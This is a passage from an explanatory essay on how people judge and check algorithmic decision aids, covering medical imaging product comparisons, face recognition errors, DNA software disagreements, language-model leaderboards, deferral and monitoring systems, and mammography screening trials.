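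Judging a product by who uses it could mislead buyers if professionals choose products partly for appearances. In Erlei and Meub (2024), *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets*, participants played experts who diagnosed clients' problems and could rent an algorithm that raised their accuracy to as much as 90%. Clients couldn't see an expert's skill, but they could see who rented the algorithm. When experts could build a reputation, those who were right 75% of the time were less likely to rent it than those who were right half the time, apparently because they feared looking unskilled.

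### Paying for stock forecasts

The price people will pay for an algorithm's advice is another measure of how good they think the algorithm is. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), 311 students in Osaka looked at one-year charts of ten unnamed American stocks and forecast each price 30 days ahead. Each forecast earned 20 points, minus one for each percentage point of error. The students then repeated the ten forecasts with a chance to buy advice. Depending on the group, the advice came from a machine-learning algorithm or from the average forecast of either 198 professional analysts or 233 other students.

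Each student named the most they would pay for the advice, from 0 to 10 points. The computer drew a random price for each forecast, and the student bought the advice at that price if it was no higher than their limit. Under this rule, people do best by stating what the advice is worth to them, since a higher limit can only add purchases at a loss and a lower one can only rule out worthwhile purchases.

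| Source of advice | Average bid | Change in forecasting score with advice | Change after paying for it | Highest bid that would have broken even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| algorithm | 5.0 | +0.1 | −3.1 | 0 |
| analysts | 4.2 | +0.9 | −2.2 | 1.9 |
| students | 3.0 | +1.2 | −1.4 | 1.1 |

The students bid the most for the least helpful advice, although the difference between their bids for the algorithm and the analysts could be due to chance. They had no information about how well any of the sources had done, so their bids reflect reputation alone. A student who had no idea what the advice was worth and picked a number near the middle of the scale would also have overpaid.

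A second experiment gave 201 people a much better chance to learn. They bid in each of 20 rounds, and after each round they saw the true price, the advice (even if they hadn't bought it) and what they had gained or lost by buying. Bids started lower than in the first experiment, were no longer higher for the algorithm than for the analysts, and fell over the rounds. But the value of the advice fell too, because people's own forecasts improved. In the last ten rounds, people were still paying for the algorithm's advice even though it no longer measurably improved their forecasts.

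Hanaki and colleagues found that people raised their bids for the algorithm when it had made their forecasts more accurate, whether or not the improvement was worth the price. Stock prices are also close to unpredictable over a month, so whether a single piece of advice looks good depends on luck. People can therefore learn much less about an adviser from twenty rounds of such feedback than from twenty rounds of yes-or-no questions.

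### Commercial products on the same patients

Buyers would choose more easily if an independent group tested rival products on the same cases. Makers' own figures aren't fairly comparable because they come from different patients and are often based on different definitions of success, as with the sepsis model.

*Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, November 2025) reports the largest such test in eye screening. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so England regularly photographs the eyes of people with diabetes, and trained graders examine the pictures. The researchers ran eight commercial systems on 1.2 million images from about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. The systems' makers had not used any of these images to build their products. The table shows how often each system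 flagged people whose eyes needed a specialist's attention and how often it flagged people whose eyes didn't.

| System | Flagged, among people who needed referral | Flagged, among people who did not |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% |
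| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% |

Some of these differences are trade-offs. NEC catches almost all disease but would send 74% of visits to a human grader, while MONA would send 23% and miss more disease. Either could suit a particular clinic, and six of the eight makers offered a second, stricter threshold. In other cases, one algorithm is plainly better. EyeArt caught more disease than Eyecheckup and raised fewer false alarms, and OphtAI beat DRISTi on both measures. Remidio matches DRISTi in the first column with less than half the false alarms, which a buyer who saw only that column would not know.

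England expects its human graders to catch more than 85% of the people who need referral and to pass more than 80% of those who don't. On the figures in the table, only Remidio meets both standards. Missing a standard matters less for these systems than for human graders, because the systems would only decide which images a person examines. A false alarm would take up a grader's time but wouldn't send anyone to hospital. All eight systems also caught at least 95% of cases of the most dangerous form of the disease, and they differed mainly in how well they detected milder damage.

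The best product for one clinic may not be the best for another. Among White patients who didn't need referral, EyeArt flagged 36% and DRISTi 54%. For Black patients, the corresponding figures were 48% and 38%, though DRISTi also missed far more disease in that group.

A smaller test in Tanzania is a stronger reason for caution, because it ranked three of the London makers' systems in a different order. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* (International Centre for Eye Health, 2026) reports how those three systems and a fourth performed on photographs of 689 people with diabetes. In London, OphtAI had caught the most disease of the three, followed by Remidio and MONA. In Tanzania, Remidio caught 93.7%, MONA 89.5% and OphtAI 83.9%. The makers may have supplied different versions or thresholds, and the Tanzanian researchers didn't design their test to pick a winner. Still,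 a clinic in Kilimanjaro that chose OphtAI because of its London results would have had the least sensitive of the three systems.

The same product's accuracy can differ as much between two tests as the accuracy of rival products does within a single test. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports that a system called IDx-DR correctly identified 68.5% of the people who didn't need referral, compared with 90.7% in an earlier trial.

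Products for finding lung cancer on chest X-rays differ even more. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* describes a May 2026 comparison of seven products on X-rays of 5,235 patients at a hospital trust in Sheffield. About 72 of the patients (1.4%) had a tumour visible on the X-ray. The most sensitive product found 77.8% of these tumours (roughly 56), and the least sensitive found 20.8% (roughly 15). Three products found more tumours than the radiologists had in their original reports, and four found fewer. Compared with those reports, one product added 10 false alarms and another added 2,039.

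The seven products also flagged different patients. Their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Whether the software marks a patient's X-ray as suspicious therefore depends heavily on which product the hospital bought. A radiologist who sees only one product's output cannot tell from it when another product would have given a different result.

Such comparisons are rare, partly because makers can refuse to take part. Only eight of the 25 makers invited to the London test joined. The study in Tanzania started with 26 systems and ended with four, after some makers declined or never replied. If makers who expect to do badly stay away, the published gap between the best and worst systems is smaller than the real one. Following Akerlof's argument, a buyer might reasonably treat a refusal as a bad sign, but a small company may also refuse because taking part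 costs money.

### Face recognition and wrongful arrests

Users can't tell from even a thorough public ranking whether one particular result is right. Few kinds of software have been compared as thoroughly as face recognition. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests hundreds of algorithms on millions of photographs and publishes each one's error rates by name. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (2019), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka tested 189 algorithms and found that false match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten or more.

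Police have nonetheless arrested people on false matches. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop, after a face search wrongly linked a still from the shop's security video to his driving licence photograph. *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025.

A good ranking doesn't prevent this, because the reliability of one search depends on facts that no benchmark can measure, most importantly whether the culprit is in the database. Suppose police run 100 searches with software that always returns its closest matches, and the culprit is in the database in 50 of them. An excellent algorithm might put the right person first in 45 of those 50, a success rate of 90%. In the other 50 searches, the person at the top of the list is always innocent, so the top match is right in only 45 of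 the 100 searches. A detective still can't tell whether the culprit is in the database for a particular search, even though NIST also tests searches for people who aren't in it and police can set the software to return only strong matches.

Image quality matters too, as it did for the scan-reading program. An algorithm that almost never fails on passport-style photographs may do much worse on a dim picture taken from above.

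A line-up, the usual check on a match, can also fail. A search through millions of faces returns the people who look most like the image, so an innocent person it returns will probably resemble the culprit. A witness who sees that person's photograph in a line-up is likely to pick it for the same reason. The person who picked Williams's photograph was a security contractor who had seen the thief only on video. Her choice seemed to confirm the match, but it relied on the same evidence, as when a doctor and an algorithm read the same X-ray. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

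### Two DNA programs and one sample

A user may also learn that two respected algorithms disagree about a case, without learning which is right. This happened in *People v. Hillary*, in which prosecutors in upstate New York charged Oral Hillary with the 2011 murder of 12-year-old Garrett Phillips. The evidence included a trace of mixed DNA from under the boy's fingernails, too faint for an analyst to interpret by eye.

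Laboratories analyse such mixtures with software that calculates a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the DNA readings are if the suspect contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did. The result from one program, TrueAllele, gave no statistical support for a link to Hillary, but the result from a rival program, STRmix, did. In 2016 the judge excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory that produced the readings had not validated the program on its own equipment and procedures. Hillary was acquitted later that year.

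The judge didn't have to decide which program was right, and their disagreement alone couldn't have shown which was. Both had done well in tests on mixtures whose contributors were known. But *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a report that year by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, concluded that such tests had established the programs' reliability only for fairly simple mixtures, with up to three contributors, where the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. Good results on those mixtures are weak evidence that the programs are reliable on a faint trace.

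Thompson (2023), in *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA*, examined a later federal case in which both programs analysed the same evidence. Both results favoured the defendant. STRmix calculated that the readings were 24 times more probable if his DNA was not in the sample than if it was, while TrueAllele calculated a figure between 1.2 million and 16.7 million. For someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, the STRmix result would imply a 4% chance that his DNA was in the sample, and the TrueAllele result would imply a chance of less than one in a million. Thompson traced the difference to technical choices, such as how strong a signal must be before the program counts it and what share of the DNA each contributor supplied.

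Riman, Iyer and Vallone (2021) compared STRmix with a third program, EuroForMix, on laboratory mixtures with known contributors. Overall, both programs distinguished true contributors from other people well, but they sometimes gave very different likelihood ratios for the same mixture. A jury's impression of a sample can therefore depend on which program was used, even when the two have nearly identical track records. Disagreement is a useful warning that the answer depends on assumptions, but a court sees it only if someone pays for a second analysis.

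### Leaderboards for language models

A public leaderboard is most useful when it tests the exact task the buyer needs done. Project AIR's *commercial AI for bone age prediction on hand XR* ranks commercial programs that estimate bone age from X-rays of the hand, using images from seven Dutch hospitals. A similar hospital choosing such a program can apply the results almost directly. People use language models for thousands of different tasks, so no single ranking of those models can match every buyer's needs this closely.

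Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types any question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model, and the gap *d* between two ratings implies how often the higher-rated model wins:

1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A 50-point gap can separate the top model from one several places below it. With that gap, voters prefer the higher-rated model's answer in 57% of comparisons, so someone who chose the lower-rated model would still get the preferred answer in the other 43%.

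The votes also measure which answer people prefer, which may not be the more accurate one. Voters often can't check the answers, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations increase readers' confidence whether or not they are right. A model can therefore gain votes by writing longer and more polished answers. The Arena's operators later started adjusting ratings for length and formatting, which reduces this problem but can't reveal errors that no voter noticed.

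Developers can also influence their ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the Arena and made only their preferred one public. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and luck typically moves each rating by about ten points, a company that publishes only the highest rating will gain about 20 points on average without improving its model.

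Other leaderboards score models on fixed sets of questions with known answers. These do measure accuracy, but a model may have seen the questions during training, which would make its score higher than its accuracy on new ones. An average over many subjects can also hide a low score in the subject that matters to the user. A model that scores 90% in nine subjects and 50% in tax law has a higher average (86%) than one that scores 80% in all ten, but an accountant should still choose the second.

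The accountant could instead test both models on her own past cases, where she knows the right answers, but small trials are unreliable. If one model is right on 90% of her cases and the other on 80%, and she tests each on 50, the worse model will match or beat the better one by chance about one time in ten. With 20 cases each, this will happen about one time in four. Someone working alone will therefore usually have to rely on a ranking based on other people's questions.

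## Algorithms that check other algorithms

Because a ranking can't show which of an algorithm's answers are wrong, some developers use other software to look for them. This software can select cases for a person to handle, warn the user that an answer may be wrong, or generate a written critique of the answer.

### Deferral

In deferral, software decides case by case whether to use the algorithm's answer or send the case to a person. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) describes such a system for medical images, called CoDoC. CoDoC learns from past cases. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) explains that it needs only three facts about each one: the diagnostic algorithm's score (from 0 for certainly no disease to 1 for certainly disease), the clinician's opinion,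 and whether the patient had the disease. CoDoC doesn't use the images or the inner workings of the algorithm, so a hospital could add it to a commercial product.

For a simple example, suppose a hospital sorts 1,000 past cases by the algorithm's score.

| Algorithm's score | Cases | Algorithm right | Clinician right | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 600 | 594 | 576 | algorithm |
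| 0.2 to 0.7 | 300 | 210 | 255 | clinician |
| above 0.7 | 100 | 92 | 88 | algorithm |

Sending only the middle range to the clinician gives 941 right answers, compared with 896 for the algorithm alone and 919 for the clinician alone. The clinician also reads fewer than a third of the images.

CoDoC also allows for the fact that a missed cancer and a false alarm are not equally bad. The hospital chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, which leaves 1 − λ for specificity. Take a score at which the algorithm would say "no disease". Let *D* be the share of all patients with the disease who have this score and whom the clinician would flag, and *H* the same share among healthy patients. The clinician should read the case if

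λ × *D* > (1 − λ) × *H*

If *D* is 3% and *H* is 1%, a hospital that weights the two equally should send the case to the clinician, but one that sets λ at 0.2 should not. Past cases include few cancers, so the raw counts at any one score depend heavily on chance, and CoDoC fits smooth curves to the counts before comparing the two sides.

A user who is shown a confidence score still has to make this comparison. In the earlier example of clear and murky cases, deferral software would have kept the algorithm's answers for the second person, because that person's record was worse than the algorithm's on both kinds of case.

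### How well CoDoC worked

The table shows some of the results, with sensitivity before specificity in each cell.

| Test | Clinicians alone | Algorithm alone | With CoDoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| British mammograms, two readers | 67.6% / 96.1% | 64.9% / 93.9% | 68.3% / 96.9% |
| New York mammograms, one reader | 96.7% / 84.5% | 86.7% / 70.0% | 96.7% / 90.9% |
| Tuberculosis X-rays, third program | 89.4% / 62.4% | 89.7% / 62.7% | 89.2% / 67.7% |
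| Tuberculosis X-rays, fifth program | 89.4% / 62.4% | 92.8% / 69.1% | 91.8% / 71.7% |

The British test covered 25,856 women. Sensitivity looks low because it includes every cancer found within 39 months of the mammogram. CoDoC would have reduced readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7, and callbacks for more tests from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. Dvijotham and colleagues put the fall in false alarms at 25%, but the specificity figures in the table imply about 20%. The New York sensitivities are based on only about 30 cancers.

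The tuberculosis test used chest X-rays from almost 24,000 people in Dhaka and five commercial programs. CoDoC improved on three of the programs, but with the two most accurate it only gave up some sensitivity to gain specificity. To find out whether a better rule could have helped with those two, the researchers let the system divide the scores into many ranges and learn from the correct answers for the test cases. Even then, it hardly beat either program alone. The radiologists may still have been right on some X-rays that these programs got wrong, but deferral can't meet the conditions for complementarity when the programs' scores barely help identify those X-rays. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before buying a deferral system.

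All of these results come from old records. The clinicians had read the images as usual, without knowing that software would later use their opinions only for doubtful cases. A radiologist who receives only doubtful cases might read them differently, and Dvijotham and Cemgil say that nobody had yet tried the system in a clinic.

### Monitoring

A hospital can also keep the radiologist in charge of every case and add a warning when the algorithm may be wrong. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with five extra models. A commercial program looks for bleeding in a brain scan, and each of the five models examines the same scan and gives its own yes or no. The more of them that agree with the program, the more confidence the radiologist can have in its answer.

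Fang and colleagues tested the monitor on 2,919 scans.

| | Program right | Program wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the program | 1,479 | 138 | 9% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

An answer that all five models gave was about a quarter as likely to be wrong as one that only some of them gave. Most of the scans on which the models differed showed faint bleeding or something that looked like blood, such as a calcium deposit.

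The monitor missed 138 of the program's 592 errors (23%), because every model agreed with the program. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* describes these errors as a small minority, but its figure of 4% is a share of all cases, including those the program got right. Radiologists are also least likely to look for these errors, because the monitor recommends extra confidence in those predictions.

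If the program reports bleeding, the monitor warns the radiologist when at most two of the five models agree with the program. If the program reports no bleeding, the monitor warns only when all five disagree. The table shows the relative gain in accuracy if radiologists correct every error the monitor flags, and how often the warning is mistaken.

| Patients with bleeding | Program reports bleeding: gain | False alarms | Program reports none: gain | False alarms |
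|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

Where bleeding is rare, many of the program's positive results are wrong, so warnings on them are valuable. Nearly all its negative results are correct, so warnings on those mostly waste time. A hospital would therefore need different settings for its emergency department and its outpatient clinic. The gains are upper limits because they assume that a radiologist who sees a warning always reaches the right answer, which the doctors and pilots in earlier experiments often failed to do.

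Building a monitor takes a lot of labelled data. This one was trained on 18,370 labelled scans, and its performance kept improving substantially until about 10,000. A hospital that can train five good models for one task is close to being able to build its own replacement for the product it is checking.

### Why correlated errors matter

Agreement between two algorithms is reassuring only to the extent that they fail on different cases. Suppose two algorithms answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and each is wrong on 100. Both are wrong on about 10 questions (0.1 × 0.1 = 1%) if their errors are independent, but on 100 if they fail on exactly the same questions.

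| Both wrong | They disagree | They agree | Chance that an agreed answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (independent errors) | 180 | 820 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 100 | 900 | 5.6% |
| 100 (identical errors) | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

In the last row, a user sees the two algorithms agree every time, but the second adds nothing. The user can't tell the three rows apart without knowing the right answers, and the pair that agrees most often is the least useful as a check.

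The brain-scan monitor shows that real errors can be far from independent. The program was wrong on 20% of the scans. If the five monitoring models had also been wrong 20% of the time, independently, all five would have endorsed fewer than one of the program's 592 errors, but all five endorsed 138. The models had different designs, but they analyzed the same scans, and a very faint bleed is hard for all of them to detect.

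Language models may share even more errors, because developers train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no known connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed.

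Polling many models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote of 15 reasonably accurate models would almost never be wrong if their errors were independent, but when these models failed on a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

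Confidence also doesn't reliably reveal errors that models share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 and several Claude models on 46 hard science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, they tended to repeat it consistently when asked again. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

### Two AI advisers and a human team

In AI review, a language model checks another model's answer and points out possible faults, and a person reads both the answer and the critique before deciding. This helps only if the reviewing model finds real faults and the person can tell them from false ones. The person must also judge two pieces of machine-written text instead of one.

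*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested a similar approach without written criticism, showing people an AI's two leading answers to 122 questions where it had low confidence. Seeing these answers made people considerably more accurate when the AI's first choice was right, but gave no meaningful benefit when it was wrong, which is when a check is supposed to help. People who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the AI's answers didn't show this pattern.

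*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied what people do with two AI advisers that may disagree. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed nine teams for two tournaments. For each of 1,440 answers, a team first agreed on its own guess, then saw each AI's answer, confidence score and explanation, and then gave a final answer.

The teams used the advice well. Their own guesses were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen AI was right 59% of the time, but their final answers were right 82% of the time. Even someone who always picked the better of the two AIs would have reached only 78%. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where it would have helped them, and replaced a correct answer of their own with a wrong one in 1.7%.

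Agreement between the AIs strongly influenced the teams. They switched to the AIs' answer 82% of the time when both gave the same right answer, but switched only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right. Relying on agreement mostly helped, but when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a right answer of their own in more than 10% of cases, compared with the usual 1.7%. Teams still kept their right answer in most such cases, and the 10% figure is rough because the published rates imply only about ten of these mistakes in the experiment.

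Agreement was more harmful when one AI repeated a team's own mistake. Teams then missed the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. They seemed to treat the two-to-one majority as decisive, although the team and the AI that agreed with it may have made the mistake for the same reason.

A researcher also watched recordings to see why teams changed their answers. Teams cited agreement between the AIs in 55% of these decisions and confidence scores in only 2%. Gor and colleagues report that decisions based on agreement were always right, which seems to conflict with the cases in which agreeing AIs misled a team. Decisions based on confidence were right about half the time, partly because a score of "90%" meant different things for different AIs.

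Unlike most users, these players knew the subject, discussed each answer and could check an explanation against clues in the question. They also got better during the tournament at choosing between AIs that disagreed. The question writers had looked for topics on which people and AIs have different weaknesses, which makes it easier for a human-AI team to do better than either alone.

In the used-car experiment, agreement between the AI's two assessments did not indicate whether its advice was right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports that people made the right final decision 66.9% of the time when they saw both assessments with explanations, and 61.8% when they saw only the overall advice. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the AI.

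### Sorting mammograms in Sweden and Germany

Breast screening programmes have gone furthest in using software to sort real patients' cases. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram, although more than 99 in 100 show no cancer. Software can direct the radiologists' effort without requiring them to judge how reliable the software is.

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to screening with AI. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, and one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, while two read those scored 10. The radiologists also saw the software's marks on suspicious areas.

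A screening programme can find more cancers simply by finding more harmless ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a mammogram that seemed normal. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
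|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% fall in AusDoc's headline is the difference between the two figures in the top row, or about 11 women, and could easily be due to chance. But the trial shows that the interval cancer rate was not meaningfully worse by the standard set in advance, and the gain in sensitivity is statistically significant. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the sorting and how much from the marks.

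*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study, which was larger but not randomised. The study followed about 460,000 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the software. The software labelled 57% of examinations "normal" in the radiologist's list. If a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert showed where to look again.

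Radiologists rejected just over half of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Those they accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of all the cancers found with the software's help, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them anyway. Each alert was easy to check, like a mark on a colonoscopy screen, because it came after the radiologist's own reading and pointed to a place on the image.

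Eisemann and colleagues estimate that screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, while radiologists recalled about the same share of women for more tests. Radiologists used the software more often for some kinds of examination than others, so these estimates are statistically adjusted to make the groups more comparable. Before adjustment, the recall rates were 44.5 per 1,000 women with the software and 38.4 without it. Adjustment can't fully replace random assignment, a weakness CancerNetwork also notes, adding that the effect on interval cancers awaits follow-up.

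The study also estimated that if nobody had read the "normal" examinations, detection would still have been 16.7% higher and recalls 15% lower than without the software. Radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations with that label in the software group. However, they knew about the label and spent an average of 39 seconds on these examinations, compared with 67 on the others. The software and a hurried radiologist may both have missed some cancers, and the number won't be known until the interval cancers are counted.

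The software is already in wide use. Vara's *PRAIM*, from its maker, says that 40% of Germany's screening centres have it.

### The case for separate roles

Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and the physician Eric Topol argued in a July 2025 editorial that medicine should rely less on AI as an adviser. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025), Rajpurkar and Topol think radiologists are torn between distrusting AI and depending on it because they don't know when to trust it and when to trust themselves. In the chest X-ray experiment, an AI's advice didn't help radiologists on average, which supports this explanation.

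One proposal is to divide the work between the AI and the radiologist. The AI can go first, for example by summarising the patient's records before the radiologist reads the scan. Alternatively, the radiologist can read the scan first and leave the AI to draft the report. Software can also assign some cases to the AI alone, some to the radiologist alone, and the rest to both.

CoDoC is an example of allocation, and MASAI comes close, although its radiologists still saw advice on the mammograms they read. MASAI is good evidence that software can direct radiologists' attention safely, but not that it can clear patients alone, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Drafting a report doesn't fully separate the roles either, because someone still has to catch the draft's mistakes. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes that publish their results, and for independent bodies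 to certify how AI works in a clinic as well as how accurate it is.

### Who checks the checker?

An algorithm that checks another algorithm needs testing just as much, and using a third algorithm to test it may repeat the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 12 cases in which one AI judge had made an error with high confidence when grading answers about health. Three other AI judges graded the same cases and repeated the error in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with about 10 expected if the judges were independent.

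An AI critic can also raise false alarms. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), models reviewed claims that contained a known flaw. A researcher who read 100 of the reviews found that 44 identified the flaw and 56 criticised something else. If a critic always objects, users can't tell from an objection alone whether a claim is flawed.

When algorithms check other algorithms, the final check has to be something other than a model's output, such as a biopsy or the cancers that appear after screening. Few hospitals keep up such checks. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026) says that most radiology AI in use lacks robust monitoring, and suggests that governments consider requiring vendors to provide it. The team that wrote the brief also developed the brain-scan monitor, so it has an interest in the recommendation, but the Epic sepsis model shows how long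 a weak product can go unchecked.

### When the patients or the scanners change

Any rule that software learns from old cases can go out of date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography system with a threshold chosen using data from around 2016. In 2023, the system ran at two London screening services without affecting patients' care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%.

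The system ranked mammograms by risk as well as before, but its scores had shifted, so the old threshold no longer corresponded to the same level of risk. The researchers noticed the problem within about two weeks and raised the threshold, which brought the flagging rates down to 6.7% and 10%. Newer scanners may have contributed to the shift. In the older data, the system flagged 10.9% of women screened on a newer model of one maker's machine and 6.3% of those screened on an older one.

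They could notice it quickly because an excess of flags is immediately obvious. If the scores had drifted downwards, the system would have missed more cancers, and that might have taken years to show. The same drift would make a deferral system decide cases that it should send to a doctor. Fang and colleagues suggest watching for drift by tracking how often the monitoring models agree with the program. This should work if a new scanner affects the models and the program differently, but if it causes the same errors in all of them, their agreement won't change.

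### What happens to readers' skill

Deferral rules also depend on how skilled the people are, and may change that skill. A radiologist who no longer reads easy mammograms sees fewer normal breasts to compare with the difficult cases, and one who no longer shares each case with a second reader has fewer chances to learn from disagreement. The drop in endoscopists' unaided detection rate after they began using AI is weak evidence of such a loss of skill.

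If readers do lose skill, the software will send them cases based on how accurate they used to be. CoDoC improved results for every reader in a test on people whose opinions it hadn't learned from, so it can tolerate some differences in skill. But all of those readers had been reading the full range of mammograms. The Swedish and German studies each enrolled women for about 20 months, which is too short to show how a career of reading only selected cases would affect readers. A programme could check whether its readers are losing skill by regularly giving them a random sample of unsorted mammograms with known outcomes, though this would take up some of the time that sorting saves.
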